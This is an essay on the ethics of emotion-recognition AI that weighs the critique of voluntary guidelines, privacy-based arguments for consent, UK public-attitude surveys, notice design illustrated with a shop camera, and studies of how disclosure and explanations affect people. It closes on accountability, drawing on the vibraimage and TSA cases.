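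The synthesis is better evidence of what the five sets of guidelines share. The only theme that appears in all five is a defined scope, meaning that a company should decide what a system is for before switching it on. People agree on this even when they disagree about the nature of emotion and about whether the technology is mostly useful or mostly dangerous.

### Are voluntary guidelines ethics washing?

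Ethics washing means adopting ethical principles for appearances, often to keep stricter rules away. Katirai quotes Urquhart and colleagues, who see AI ethics becoming a branding exercise similar to corporate social responsibility. They argue that a company that writes its own principles controls "the terms on which they are judged publicly" and moves attention away from law, which would hold it more accountable. Some firms do go beyond what the law requires, but others use the same language without acting on it, and outsiders find it hard to tell them apart.

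Katirai adds that guidelines can distract from the question of whether anyone should build these systems. Guidelines on how to read emotions responsibly assume that companies may read them. Stark and Hoey argue that safeguards are important but insufficient, because the choice of emotional model and proxy data may decide whether a system should exist. ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation, wants these systems banned. Companies can also move data collection and deployment to countries with weaker privacy laws, where guidelines may be the only rules that apply.

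The objection is strongest against principles that a company writes for its own products. It is weaker against the academic sets, which were mostly written by people with nothing to sell, but any company can put an academic's checklist on its website. The IEEE working group saw the danger early, warning in *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* that a standard too open to interpretation might "lack teeth" or let critics dismiss it as "ethical whitewashing". But its members did not think it was their place to prescribe one correct set of ethics, and they settled on a mixture of normative guidance and tools for self-assessment. The guidance gives outsiders something definite to hold a company to, but self-assessment leaves the company judging itself, which is what the critics complain about.

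In *Emulated Empathy*, McStay (2025) asks whether a soft-law standard can counter the risks of AI that emulates empathy, such as manipulation and the commodification of people's inner lives. McStay proposes combining soft law with regulatory safeguards. This gives the critics a good part of what they want, since it does not claim that voluntary standards are enough. McStay has a stake in the matter, having chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7014.1, the standard the paper discusses most.

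There are still good reasons to write soft law. Ong concedes that ethical guidelines carry no "hard" power but thinks they can clarify what a profession accepts, prompt universities, journals and funders to adopt their own policies, and help regulators draft laws that fit the technology. The British government body that cited McStay and Pavliscak's checklist is a small example of guidelines reaching policymakers. An IEEE newsletter article on the newer standard says that some parts of the world prefer soft law and don't intend to write detailed AI laws, so a voluntary standard may be the only realistic option there.

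A check by somebody outside the company would make it hard to adopt a guideline just for show. Ong recommends independent scientific review of each product and suggests that governments copy the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software that vendors submit. Face recognition suits that kind of test because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A public test of emotional AI would be harder because only the person in the photograph can say what they felt, and sometimes even they can't. An auditor could much more easily check whether a company told people about the analysis, asked them first and deleted their data when they changed their minds.

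## Why should reading emotions require consent?

Checking whether a company asked people before it analysed their feelings is only useful if the company had a duty to ask. Businesses do many things without permission: a shop counts its visitors, and a call centre times its calls. The guidelines mostly state the duty without defending it at length. Philosophers and lawyers who work on privacy have said more, and much of what they say fits into one argument:

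1. Feelings are intimate.
2. People control the outward signs of their feelings only partly, so they cannot easily withhold them.
3. Someone who infers a person's feelings gains power over that person.
4. When information is intimate, hard to withhold and a source of power, the person it describes should decide who gets it.
5. Therefore people should decide whether anyone uses software to infer their feelings.

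The first three premises are roughly factual, so evidence can strengthen or weaken them. The fourth is a moral principle. Someone could accept the other three and still think a regulator should decide who may analyse feelings.

### How private is a feeling?

The idea that feelings deserve protection is much older than emotional AI. In 1890, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right to decide how far one's "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions shall be communicated to others". Shmatikov quotes this line in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as a definition of the common-law right to privacy.

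Ienca and Malgieri (2022), in *Mental data protection and the GDPR*, update the idea with the concept of mental data. They define it as any data that someone can organise and process to infer a person's mental states, including thoughts, feelings, wants and intentions. The concept covers far more than brain scans because it depends on what the data can reveal. A recording of a phone call is mental data if a company can infer the caller's mood from it, but a brain measurement that shows only anatomy is not.

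They give two main reasons to treat mental data with more care than data such as step counts. First, mental states are closely tied to identity, autonomy and freedom of thought. Second, mental data may include things a person has thought or intended but never said or done. If outsiders can access those, people can't keep anything private.

Ienca and Malgieri don't think machines can read minds. They think current technology can detect that a person is afraid but not what the person is afraid of. The evidence on faces doesn't support even that much. Without knowing what a caller is afraid of, a company could learn only a limited amount from one call.

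Some feelings are also more private than others. A shopper's boredom with a poster is hardly private, but the grief of a shopper who has just come from a hospital may be. A company finds out which kind of feeling it has detected only after making the inference, so it has a reason to ask for consent before the analysis starts. Katirai notes that software that follows someone's emotions over time may also end up tracking depression or another mood disorder, even if no one intended it to.

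### Why can't people just hide their feelings?

People often feel an emotion without making the expected face, so they may be able to hide a good deal from a camera. If expressions were automatic, as basic emotion theory suggests, nobody could hide a feeling, and the premise that people cannot control what they reveal would be plainly true. Ienca and Malgieri report that some scholars consider brain data especially sensitive partly because people have less conscious control over it than over other data, which implies that they have more control over their faces and voices.

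The argument for consent can hold even if people are able to hide their emotions. Nobody can phone a company without using their voice or walk into a shop without showing their face. A caller who wants to hide irritation has to know that it is being measured and keep hiding it for the whole call. If the company analyses calls secretly, the caller doesn't know there is a reason to try.

### What power does the inference give?

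A company might use a reading of someone's emotions to influence them, for example by showing them an advert at a weak moment, or to decide something about them, such as whether to offer them a job.

Bakir, Laffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed the limited evidence in *On manipulation by emotional AI* and found that nobody knows whether companies can manipulate people by reading their faces, voices or bodies. More research exists on social media, where platforms infer feelings from what people post and click. Researchers who changed people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US election found large effects on what people did online but no measurable effect on their political attitudes or belief in false claims. They acknowledged that attitudes and beliefs might not have changed because the study started late in the campaign.

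Power over decisions is much easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on the software working. A recruiter who believes an anxiety score can reject an applicant whether or not the applicant was anxious. In *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss interviewed 13 American adults. One participant was not particularly bothered that software might predict her emotions, but she would mind a lot if the predictions reached someone with direct power over her who acted on them.

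Monitoring might also do harm when nobody acts on the results. Steinert and Friedrich (2019), in *Wired Emotions*, discuss four such harms:

- Loss of autonomy and authenticity: people who know that something is tracking their feelings may begin to behave for the tracker.
- Stereotypes: people already have biased ideas about the emotions of men and women, or of the young and the old, and a product can build these in and spread them.
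- Alienation: headphones that choose music to suit the wearer's mood give the wearer less reason to notice that mood or think about it.
- Social pressure: people may feel they have to manage their emotions in order to count as normal.

Steinert and Friedrich wrote about devices that read emotions from brain signals, and Katirai extends their list of harms to emotional surveillance in general. These harms are plausible but speculative. For instance, the worry about stereotypes rests on an analogy with apps that track people's sex lives. Steinert and Friedrich also say that feedback about people's own emotions can increase their autonomy by helping them control those emotions.

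Asking permission would prevent only some of these harms. A worker who can refuse monitoring is under less pressure to act cheerful. But someone who agreed to wear the headphones may still lose touch with their moods, and stereotypes affect people who have never used the product.

### Why should the person decide?

One argument for letting individuals decide, at least within limits that a regulator sets, is that they know best how a disclosure would harm them. A regulator can't tell which caller has an abusive husband who reads the phone bill, or which employee is hiding a bereavement from colleagues.

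The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy differently, as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy or control (*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, 2019). In her account, social contexts such as medicine, education and work each have their own norms about who may learn what, and a flow of information that breaks those norms violates privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who can appropriately tell a doctor about their physical condition but has no reason to reveal their salary.

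To compare two flows, Nissenbaum specifies five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it moves, which she calls the transmission principle. Applied to the phone company, they show how much changes when software joins the call:

| | An agent listens | Software scores the call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The caller | The caller |
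| Sender | The caller | The company's recording system |
| Recipient | The agent | A supervisor, and perhaps the developer |
| Type of information | What the caller says and how they sound | An anger score |
| Transmission principle | Each can hear the other and ask questions | The company records and keeps the score, and the caller never sees it |

A company that says "our agents have always noticed when callers are angry" is describing a different flow of information from the one it has introduced with emotional AI. Only the subject, the caller, is the same in both.

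Nissenbaum also asks whether the norms for simple data are enough to govern what someone infers from it. In the call centre, people may accept that a company records calls to settle disputes without accepting that it infers their mood from the same recordings. This supports a rule in several guidelines that permission for one purpose does not cover another.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, gives consent a smaller role than the numbered argument does. She criticises the "notice and choice" approach common on websites, under which a company may do anything as long as it tells people and lets them refuse. She argues that clearer privacy policies cannot repair this approach, because it assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wants rules for each context that limit what a company may collect and share.

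The two accounts still agree on a good deal. Few contexts have settled norms that allow a machine to score people's feelings, so a company can't claim that everybody expects it, and asking is the obvious way to find out whether a person accepts it. But the accounts differ over whether consent is enough. Under the numbered argument it is, while under Nissenbaum's account, a school that scored pupils' feelings and sold the results to advertisers could be violating their privacy even if every family had signed a consent form.

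### Does it matter whether the software works?

The argument so far has mostly assumed that the software detects real feelings, but it often does not. Katirai argues that systems that work as their makers claim may reveal things people do not want others to know, while systems that don't may give others false beliefs about people. Katirai sees this dilemma as a reason to question emotion recognition as a whole.

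Katirai cites Straw's warning that software used in medicine might reveal thoughts or conditions a patient did not mean to disclose to a doctor. The software might also misdiagnose the patient, and it would then be hard to say who was responsible.

Real systems both expose people's feelings and attribute false ones to them. In the invented call centre, the system correctly flagged 40 callers, exposing a feeling they may have wanted to hide, and wrongly flagged 95 others, attributing to them a feeling they did not have. Improving the software would move people from one group to the other, but they would still have reason to object. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Katirai cites ARTICLE 19 on the risk that these systems judge neurodivergent people by norms of behaviour that don't fit them.

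Consent deals better with exposure than with error. A person who agrees to reveal their mood is no longer exposed against their will. It is harder to see why anyone would agree to a false reading, and people can sensibly accept that risk only if they know how often false readings happen and can challenge them. The participants in Andalibi and Buss missed this chance to challenge. In conversation, a person can say "I'm not angry, I'm just tired", but when software reads their emotions, they may not know there is anything to correct.

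The dilemma shows that a company has a duty to ask for consent even if its system is accurate, and also if the system is inaccurate but somebody acts on the results. It doesn't rule out building these systems. Many medical tests also reveal unwelcome facts when they work and mislead people when they fail, and patients take them because the expected benefit is worth it.

### People read faces without asking

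Friends, colleagues and shop assistants infer our feelings all day, and we don't expect them to ask permission. One person Andalibi and Buss interviewed did not find emotion recognition disturbing since, she said, people make assumptions about each other all the time.

People in public can usually see when a passer-by is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through a camera. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, uses this lack of reciprocity to answer those who defend public cameras by saying that any passer-by could see the same thing. She concludes that public surveillance can violate a right to privacy.

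Emotional AI also turns a passing impression into a record. A call-center agent who notices that a caller sounds upset will probably forget it by the evening, but an emotion score can stay on the caller's file for years and reach people who never heard the call. Norms also apply to the impressions people form of each other. People can object to a stranger who stares at them, and Nissenbaum mentions the anger we feel when a good friend tells others about our troubled marriage.

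This reply works less well against software that does only what a person would do. Suppose a phone detects irritation in its owner's voice and gives shorter answers, but stores and sends nothing. The owner can switch the feature off and is the only person affected. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told an interviewer in 2016 that he would accept a phone that calmed him down when he was angry, if he knew about the tracking and controlled whether the data left the device. Asking for consent still makes sense, but one clear question during setup would probably be enough.

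A harder case is an agent who types "customer angry" in the caller's file. Companies kept such notes long before emotional AI, and the notes also turn an impression into a record that others can read. Either companies should be more careful with them, or the case for consent depends on more than the existence of a record. Part of the difference is scale, since an agent makes a note when it seems useful for handling the call, while software can score every caller even if nobody has a reason to want the score.

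### If nobody is identified

Many developers say their products do not identify anyone. A camera above a shelf, for example, might report only that 40% of shoppers smiled at a display. If no one can connect a reading to a name, it is not obvious who has been wronged or who the shop should have asked for consent.

In *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life*, McStay (2020) assumes the developers' claim is true and asks what would still be wrong. One answer is dignity. McStay cites the legal scholar Orla Lynskey's example of an intrusive strip-search, which plainly violates privacy even though data protection law barely covers it. The search is wrong because of what someone does to a person's body, whether or not anyone records the person's name. McStay thinks emotional life is similar, and that people should be able to stop businesses from using theirs as raw material.

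Critics can fairly say that a smile in a shop is not like a naked body, because the shopper has already shown it to everyone in the aisle. The comparison is more convincing for more intimate feelings, and a smile at a display may not be very intimate.

McStay's other, stronger answer concerns groups. The philosopher Luciano Floridi compares data profiling to fishing: the net is out for the whole shoal, so anyone who wants to save one sardine has to protect the shoal. McStay imagines commuters who pass through the same station every day. An advertiser could learn how they react as a group and treat them differently from commuters elsewhere in the city, without knowing who they are. An outdoor advert with a camera can go further and change its message in response to the reaction of a person looking at it, without needing to know their name.

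Gus Hosein of the campaign group Privacy International, speaking for himself in an interview with McStay, said an anonymous system is "still taking something from me". People in the industry accepted part of this at a London workshop in September 2016, where McStay asked 21 participants from technology firms, regulators, universities and campaign groups to write rules for using data about emotions. The participants agreed that companies should not use such data covertly, whether or not the system identified anyone.

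Of the 108 interviews McStay conducted between 2015 and 2017, 33 dealt with systems that do not identify people. Most interviewees from industry and campaign groups supported opt-in consent, though some had commercial motives. One interviewee from a global technology firm said clients were holding back because they feared bad publicity. The main exceptions were advertisers and retailers, few of whom saw a problem with detecting emotions in public if the data was not legally personal. McStay called the agreement a "weak consensus" and expected it to be short-lived.

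The group argument shows that anonymous analysis can affect people, but also that individual consent has limits. If nine in ten commuters agree and the advertiser learns from them, the tenth will see the same adverts despite refusing to contribute data, because they still belong to the group. McStay cites a proposal by Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics, that someone should make an educated guess about what the group would value if its members could meet and act together. That is a job for a regulator or a public body. So the objection somewhat weakens the conclusion that each person should decide, although it does not show that anonymous analysis is harmless.

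### Would consent cost lives?

Suppose the phone company's software could detect that a caller was thinking of suicide. If the company needed permission to listen for this, it would miss callers who had refused or had never been asked. Some of the people most in need of help might be the least likely to agree. Ienca and Malgieri describe real benefits from such technologies, including affordable mental health care and remote monitoring for patients who cannot see a doctor in person.

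Asking for consent would preserve most of these benefits. A patient can sign up for monitoring while well, much as people leave instructions about their medical care in case they become too ill to decide. Ienca and Malgieri think consent is more likely to be freely given when the analysis serves an interest the person has expressed, such as keeping track of their own mental health, than when it serves only the company. Requiring consent therefore puts the heaviest burden on uses such as targeted advertising, where the public would lose the least.

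Emergencies can also be an exception to the rule. Doctors treat unconscious patients without permission, but consent is still the norm in medicine. An exception for emotional AI needs good evidence that the system detects crises and that someone will respond well when it does. Crises are rare, so most alerts could be false, and a false alert can lead to a frightening visit from the police.

The most practical reply is that secret monitoring may drive away the people it is supposed to help. Many of the people Andalibi and Buss interviewed said they would post less, write more vaguely or leave if they knew a social media site was inferring their emotions. A person who used to write openly about despair might then write nothing, and neither the software nor their friends would see the warning. Andalibi and Buss acknowledge that people do not always do what they predict, so this is a risk and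 not a measured effect.

If people can refuse emotional AI, some will refuse help that would have saved them. Doctors accept the same outcome when they let competent patients turn down treatment, and anyone who defends consent for emotional AI has to accept it too.

### What the public says

The largest early survey is McStay's. In November 2015, the polling firm ICM Unlimited asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK five questions online. The questions covered software that looks for brands and facial expressions in social media photos, adverts that react to faces, games that track players' bodies, films that change with viewers' reactions, and voice search that detects mood. The table gives the average percentages across the five questions.

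| Answer | All | 18–24 | 25–34 | 35–44 | 45–54 | 55–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not OK | 50.6 | 31.4 | 38.7 | 48.6 | 48.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| OK if anonymised | 30.7 | 43.1 | 35.5 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
| OK if linked to personal information | 8.3 | 13.7 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Don't know | 10.4 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

Half of the respondents rejected emotion detection outright. Another 39% accepted it in some form, but nearly four in five of those wanted the data anonymised. Many people therefore see some merit in the developers' defence, though it does not persuade the majority. Only age made a noticeable difference to the responses; gender, social class, region and the type of technology did not.

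In the summer of 2022, Bakir and colleagues asked a new UK sample of the same size about ten uses of emotional AI. For most of these uses, a majority of people were uncomfortable. Opinion was divided on toys that respond to the emotion in a child's voice: 38% were comfortable with them, 34% were uncomfortable and 28% did not know. But 68% were concerned about where the data would go and who could use it, for instance to sell the child more toys, and 63% were concerned about what the toy might tell the child.

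People can evidently like a product and distrust the company behind it. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 44% were comfortable with the toy and 67% were concerned about the data. The wording may have affected the results, though. To say they were comfortable, people also had to agree that the toy sounded like fun and that they wished they'd had one as a child, so someone who approved of the toy but found it dull had no good answer.

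Bakir and colleagues had prepared for the survey with ten online focus groups in 2021, with 46 people in all. Moderators took each group through a story about everyday emotional AI, with a good and a bad outcome for most situations. Participants liked content that was fun or relevant, and some thought the toy could help busy parents, but many still disliked the profiling itself. One man, called Theo in the report, said of emotion, "We own it." McStay, following Floridi, warns against comparing personal information with property, though ownership is a natural way to argue for consent. People can sell a car and give up all say over it, whereas intimate information remains part of who they are. This helps explain why people should be able to withdraw their consent to emotional AI.

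The interviews by Andalibi and Buss give the clearest view of people's reasons. The 13 participants imagined that a site they used had inferred their feelings from something they had posted. Several compared such data to a therapist's notes. One objected that "No one gave the permission", and others said the analysis was invasive whatever its purpose. Four were not entirely uncomfortable. The participants had posted about emotional experiences in the past year, few were men, and most had some college education, so the study doesn't show how common these reasons are.

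Andalibi and Buss caution that UK figures on attitudes toward emotional AI may not apply to the United States, which has different rules and privacy norms. Katirai reports a study by Mantello and colleagues which found that men, East Asians, people with higher incomes and more education, and people from collectivist backgrounds were more accepting of emotional AI at work. Katirai observes that several of these traits are common among the people who decide where companies use the technology, so they may underestimate how much others mind.

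### What an attitude survey can settle

A survey cannot show that reading emotions without consent is wrong, because a majority can approve of something unjust or object to something harmless. A majority also cannot consent for anyone else. If 95% of callers were happy to have their voices analysed, the other 5% would have just as much reason to want to be asked.

The UK surveys do not measure support for consent directly, either. The 2015 answer options let people accept emotion detection with or without anonymity, but none made acceptance depend on being asked first. Some of the 50.6% might have agreed if a company had asked and explained the benefit, and others might have wanted a ban. The questions were also hypothetical, and respondents learned about the technology from a few sentences.

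Opinions also change. Both surveys took place before ChatGPT made conversation with machines ordinary, and McStay expected opposition to fall as younger people replaced older ones. People who were 18 to 24 in 2015 were about 25 to 31 in 2022, when the 25-to-34 age group was the most comfortable with the toys, at 48%. This fits McStay's expectation, though the two surveys asked different questions. If the duty to ask rested on public disapproval, it would fade as people got used to the technology. The numbered argument does not have this weakness, because a feeling can be intimate and useful to an employer even when nobody is shocked that a machine can detect it.

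A company that reads its customers' emotions without asking may assume that they would not mind. Surveys can test that assumption. In 2015 it would have been wrong for about half of the UK public, and the company could not have known whether a particular customer minded without asking.

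## What should people be told, and does telling them help?

A company has to explain what it plans to do before it can ask customers whether they mind. A notice about emotional AI can cover seven facts, and a company can easily disclose one and omit the rest.

| Fact | What a person who knows it can do |
|---|---|
| A system is operating | Ask about it, avoid it or complain |
| Which signals it uses | Switch off a camera, or write instead of phoning |
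| Which feelings it infers | Judge how private the reading is, and whether software could plausibly make it |
| How often it is wrong | Decide whether to risk a false reading |
| What the company does with the result | Weigh the benefit against the harm, and notice if the use changes |
| Who receives the result | Object to a particular recipient, such as an insurer |
| How to refuse or correct it | Say no without losing the service, or challenge a mistake |

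Consent depends on knowing most of these things. People who dislike every such system can refuse once they know one is operating, but other people's answers depend on the details. Their consent is informed only if they know what the software infers and how often it is wrong, and specific only if they know the purpose and who receives the data. They also need to know how to refuse or change their minds.

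An accurate sign can still mislead people. In *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) point out that companies can run new analysis on footage that ordinary cameras have already collected. A shopper who has read a security camera sign knows that the shop records video, but not that it might later use the video to estimate moods.

*Suspect AI* (Wright, 2020), a study of one emotion recognition system, uses John Danaher's distinction between hidden and opaque systems. A system is hidden if it collects data covertly, and opaque if people can't find out how it works. A one-line sign is enough to stop a system being hidden. Telling people the other facts in the table makes it less opaque.

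### Three notices for one camera

Suppose a shop puts a camera above its printer ink. Software estimates whether a shopper is frustrated, so that an assistant can come and help. The shop also uses the scores to choose its stock and shares them with the ink manufacturers. It could put up any of these notices:

- The bare notice: "Emotion recognition cameras operate in this shop."
- The purpose notice: "A camera above the printer ink films your face and estimates whether you are frustrated. We use the result to send an assistant to help you and to choose which products to sell. Our managers and the ink manufacturers see the results."
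- The full notice: everything in the purpose notice, plus "When the camera marks a shopper as frustrated, it is wrong six times out of ten. We sell the same ink at the counter, where there is no camera. If we have misjudged you, tell any assistant, who will delete the result."

A shopper who reads the bare notice can stay, leave or ask a question. But they can't tell from it whether the camera is used to spot thieves or people who need help, so someone who would accept one use and refuse the other has to guess.

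The purpose notice lets a shopper weigh help they would welcome against having manufacturers study their reactions, which they don't want. If the shop later uses the scores to pick out likely shoplifters, the shopper can show that the shop broke its word. But most people who read the notice would assume that the camera works, and anyone who objects has to go without ink.

The full notice lets shoppers refuse and still buy the ink. It also lets them recognize that an assistant's sudden offer of help is based on a guess, and correct the guess. It is the only one of the three that gives the shop a reasonable basis for claiming consent, though shoppers still don't learn how long the shop keeps the scores.

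Which error rate a company discloses also matters. If few shoppers are frustrated, the shop could truthfully advertise high accuracy even though most of its flags are wrong, as with the call centre's anger detector. A guideline that only asks companies to disclose accuracy lets them leave out how many of their flags are wrong.

### Which facts change people's decisions?

The purpose of a camera strongly affects whether people accept it. Zhang and colleagues followed 123 people in and around Pittsburgh for ten days each in 2019. A phone app tracked where they went and, when they reached a shop, gym or workplace, described a way cameras there might analyse them. The descriptions were plausible but not necessarily true. Some involved emotions, such as adverts that respond to people's expressions. For each of 2,328 scenarios, participants said whether they would allow the practice and whether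 they would want to know about it.

Participants would have allowed ordinary security cameras with no analysis in close to 70% of cases, but cameras that predicted employees' productivity in barely 20%. In a statistical model that controlled for other features, the odds of refusal were 23.5 times as high for productivity predictions as for ordinary cameras, and 29 times as high for health predictions. Participants' answers differed little between targeted adverts that identified the viewer and those that did not, which suggests that promising anonymity would not win over many of the people who object.

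Participants who wanted to know about a camera did not necessarily want to refuse it. About 60% wanted notice of ordinary security cameras, at least on their first visit, but only about 30% would have refused them. Across all the scenarios, refusing a practice and wanting notice of it were almost uncorrelated (0.05). A shop therefore can't assume that customers don't want notice just because they don't object.

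Notices can also wear people out. At the start, 51% of participants wanted a notice every time they came within range of facial recognition. By the end, 44% of that group had opted for fewer, and one said that getting several would be "really annoying". Others still wanted every notice so they would not grow complacent. Zhang and colleagues propose an app that learns each person's preferences, passes on only the notices they want and sends refusals on their behalf. The app would work only if companies announced their cameras in a standard format and honoured the refusals.

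The ten days also changed what people understood. Of the 123 participants, 74 said they had become more aware of what these cameras could do, and a third of all participants rated their knowledge lower than at the start, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. They became more likely to refuse as the study went on, though some became more accepting of particular uses. The sample was young and well educated, and participants were describing what they would do about cameras that may not exist.

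People may learn more from trying a system than from reading about one. The Hume Initiative wants developers to let the people affected observe and study how a system behaves. Since most commercial products are proprietary, researchers at Georgia Tech (2025) built their own system for inferring emotions from faces and let people try it in workshops. Someone who sees software label their resting face "contempt" learns something about its reliability that they might not grasp from an accuracy percentage.

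### Does knowing about the sensors protect people?

Knowing about a system may change what people think of it without changing its effect on them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual reality headsets and talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The headsets measured heart rate and pupil size throughout. Each person had four conversations, and in two of them the chatbot received the measurements and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Participants first had one conversation of each kind without knowing about this. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more conversation of each kind.

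While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had their measurements and 2.33 when it did not. Once they knew, the gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which could easily be chance in a group this small. But people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without, and Wei and colleagues found no evidence that this difference depended on whether people knew about the sensing.

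If that is right, disclosure made people think less of the chatbot while it went on influencing them as much as before. But the evidence is limited. Disclosure always came halfway through, so the drop in ratings might have had another cause, such as fatigue, and 24 people are too few to rule out that knowing gave them some protection. The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more assertions, and this change of style may have persuaded people. Still, in 2024 Bakir and colleagues found no good evidence on whether companies can manipulate people by reading their bodies, and this experiment is an early sign that they might be able to.

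The disclosure was also weak. Participants learned which signals the chatbot was reading, but not what it inferred from them or when it acted on the inference. One participant said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues recommend a constant indicator that shows when software is using such data, a log that independent evaluators can check, and a way to turn the sensing off without losing the service.

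### Does it help to explain a reading?

A company can also explain how its software reached a particular result. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *What Are You Hiding?*, tested this kind of explanation with 41 people, who each wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. As they typed, a meter estimated how positive or negative the writing was. Some of them also saw each word highlighted to show how it affected the meter. Participants then rated the meter's accuracy from 1 to 7. The table gives the ratings predicted by the researchers' statistical model, depending on how far the meter's estimate was from the writer's own view of the text.

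| Gap between the meter and the writer (points on a 7-point scale) | Meter only | Meter with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

People who saw only the mood meter judged it by its result, while people who also saw the highlighting that explained its reading doubted it even when it agreed with them, and were more forgiving when it didn't. Their doubts were reasonable, since the model behind the meter explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods. One person wrote, "Family is bad for me but it was marked in green." Their forgiveness is more worrying, because someone who accepts a wrong reading because it came with an explanation is less likely to challenge it.

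Springer and Whittaker suggest that software should explain itself only when it detects that a result has surprised the user, so that people don't "unduly question the application". This would help a company keep its users' confidence. But people deciding whether to consent need to know about the software's weaknesses beforehand, even when its results look right.

False explanations can still please people. Hossain, Clapp and Novak (2025), in *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency on User Experience and Physiological Responses*, gave 93 people at the University of Cincinnati computer tasks that supposedly became harder or easier in response to their breathing. The difficulty actually followed a script that simulated a system that is right two-thirds of the time. Participants who received a reason for each change, such as slow breathing, enjoyed the tasks more and felt more competent than those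 who saw only the changes, but they did not find the work any lighter. Likewise, *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* reports that transparency reduced people's unease about giving a robot personal data. A company testing a notice could therefore find that customers feel better after reading it, even if it tells them nothing true or useful.

Wider research on how explanations affect trust has produced inconsistent findings, according to *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2025), an experiment with 227 users of a dating site. The paper proposes that the effect depends on whether the system performs as well as people expected.

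Disclosure can also have drawbacks. Babaee and Shank (2025), in *Trust and Procedural Justice Mediate the Effects of AI Hiring*, found that people were less interested in applying to organisations that use AI in hiring. Disclosure still serves these applicants, because they used it to make a choice, though employers may see the finding as a reason to keep quiet. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, note that AI can help people calm down by rethinking what made them angry, but that this works less well when they know the help comes from AI. A service that discloses its use of AI may therefore be slightly less soothing.

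None of these experiments tested notices like the shop's. They used imagined cameras, a writing tool, a laboratory chatbot and a scripted task. None measured whether people understood an error rate for emotional AI, or whether a company's real customers refused more often after reading one. A regulator would need that evidence to choose between the purpose notice and the full notice.

### Will people hide their feelings?

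People who know that software is judging them may change how they behave. According to the University of St. Gallen's *artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, job applicants who know that AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical and put less emphasis on emotional intelligence, creativity and intuition. The research concerned AI assessment in general, but with emotional AI, people have even more obvious things to control, their faces and voices. Katirai reports McStay's concern that pupils would express less emotion if software monitored them in class, and a warning from Cooney and colleagues that one day only the richest people might be able to hide their true feelings.

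Job applicants perform for the software because a decision depends on the score, much as they do for a human interviewer. A company might keep the software secret in the hope of getting more natural behaviour and better data, but the decision would still depend on the score, and applicants would lose the chance to respond. Secrecy also works only until people find out. Once they learn that some shops analyse faces without a sign, they have a reason to guard their expressions in every shop, whereas reliable notices would let them relax in shops without one.

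Telling people more might reduce the problem. The St. Gallen researchers' article *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, advises employers to explain what the AI evaluates, not just disclose that they use it. This would help applicants who hide their creativity because they assume a machine won't value it. The researchers expect the EU's new disclosure duties to lead more applicants to change their behaviour in such ways.

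But details can also help people adjust their behaviour more precisely. When the script in the Cincinnati experiment made a wrong adjustment, participants given the most detailed explanations changed their breathing more than those given the least detailed ones, perhaps to steer the system back. That control is useful in such a task, but in a job interview it would reward the applicants who are best at producing the right expression. If an employer's software gives meaningful scores only when applicants don't know what it measures, the employer can't get informed consent without making the scores meaningless.

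### What if nobody answers for the result?

A harder criticism is that transparency changes little unless someone is accountable for what the system does. Katirai takes this point from Wright, who uses the example of vibraimage, software that films tiny head movements and turns them into scores for aggression, stress, charm and other qualities. Its users in Russia, China, Japan and South Korea have included police, airport security and operators of nuclear power stations.

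Wright took the test at the office of its Japanese distributor, where the senior managing director went through each score and gave the normal range for many of them. Wright scored 52.4 for aggression, just above the normal range of 20 to 50. The director said, "Probably you yourself didn't know this," and then told Wright that he was "potentially" a very aggressive person.

Wright knew that the system was operating, which signals it used and which qualities it was supposed to detect, but could not judge the score because there are no reliable figures on the system's accuracy. Researchers who compared vibraimage with existing psychological tests concluded that they could not say what it measures. A company cannot disclose an error rate that nobody has established, and publishing the code would not produce one. It is also hard for people to correct their scores when the seller treats the software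 as a better judge than they are. The distributor's brochure promotes the data as objective because it does not depend on self-assessment.

Wright draws on Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who argue that looking inside an algorithm is not enough to hold anyone accountable, and that critics should examine the whole system of people and technology around it. That includes who sells the software, who buys it and who acts on the scores. Another of Wright's examples shows why this matters. From 2007, the US Transportation Security Administration spent $900 million on a programme to pick out suspicious airport passengers by their behaviour. In 2013 the Department of Homeland Security and the Government Accountability Office both judged it ineffective, which passengers could not have discovered from even a complete sign.

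The full notice in the ink aisle has the same weakness. The shop worked out its own error rate, and customers can't check the figure or force the shop to act on it. Somebody outside the shop has to be able to inspect the records and impose a penalty if the notice is false.

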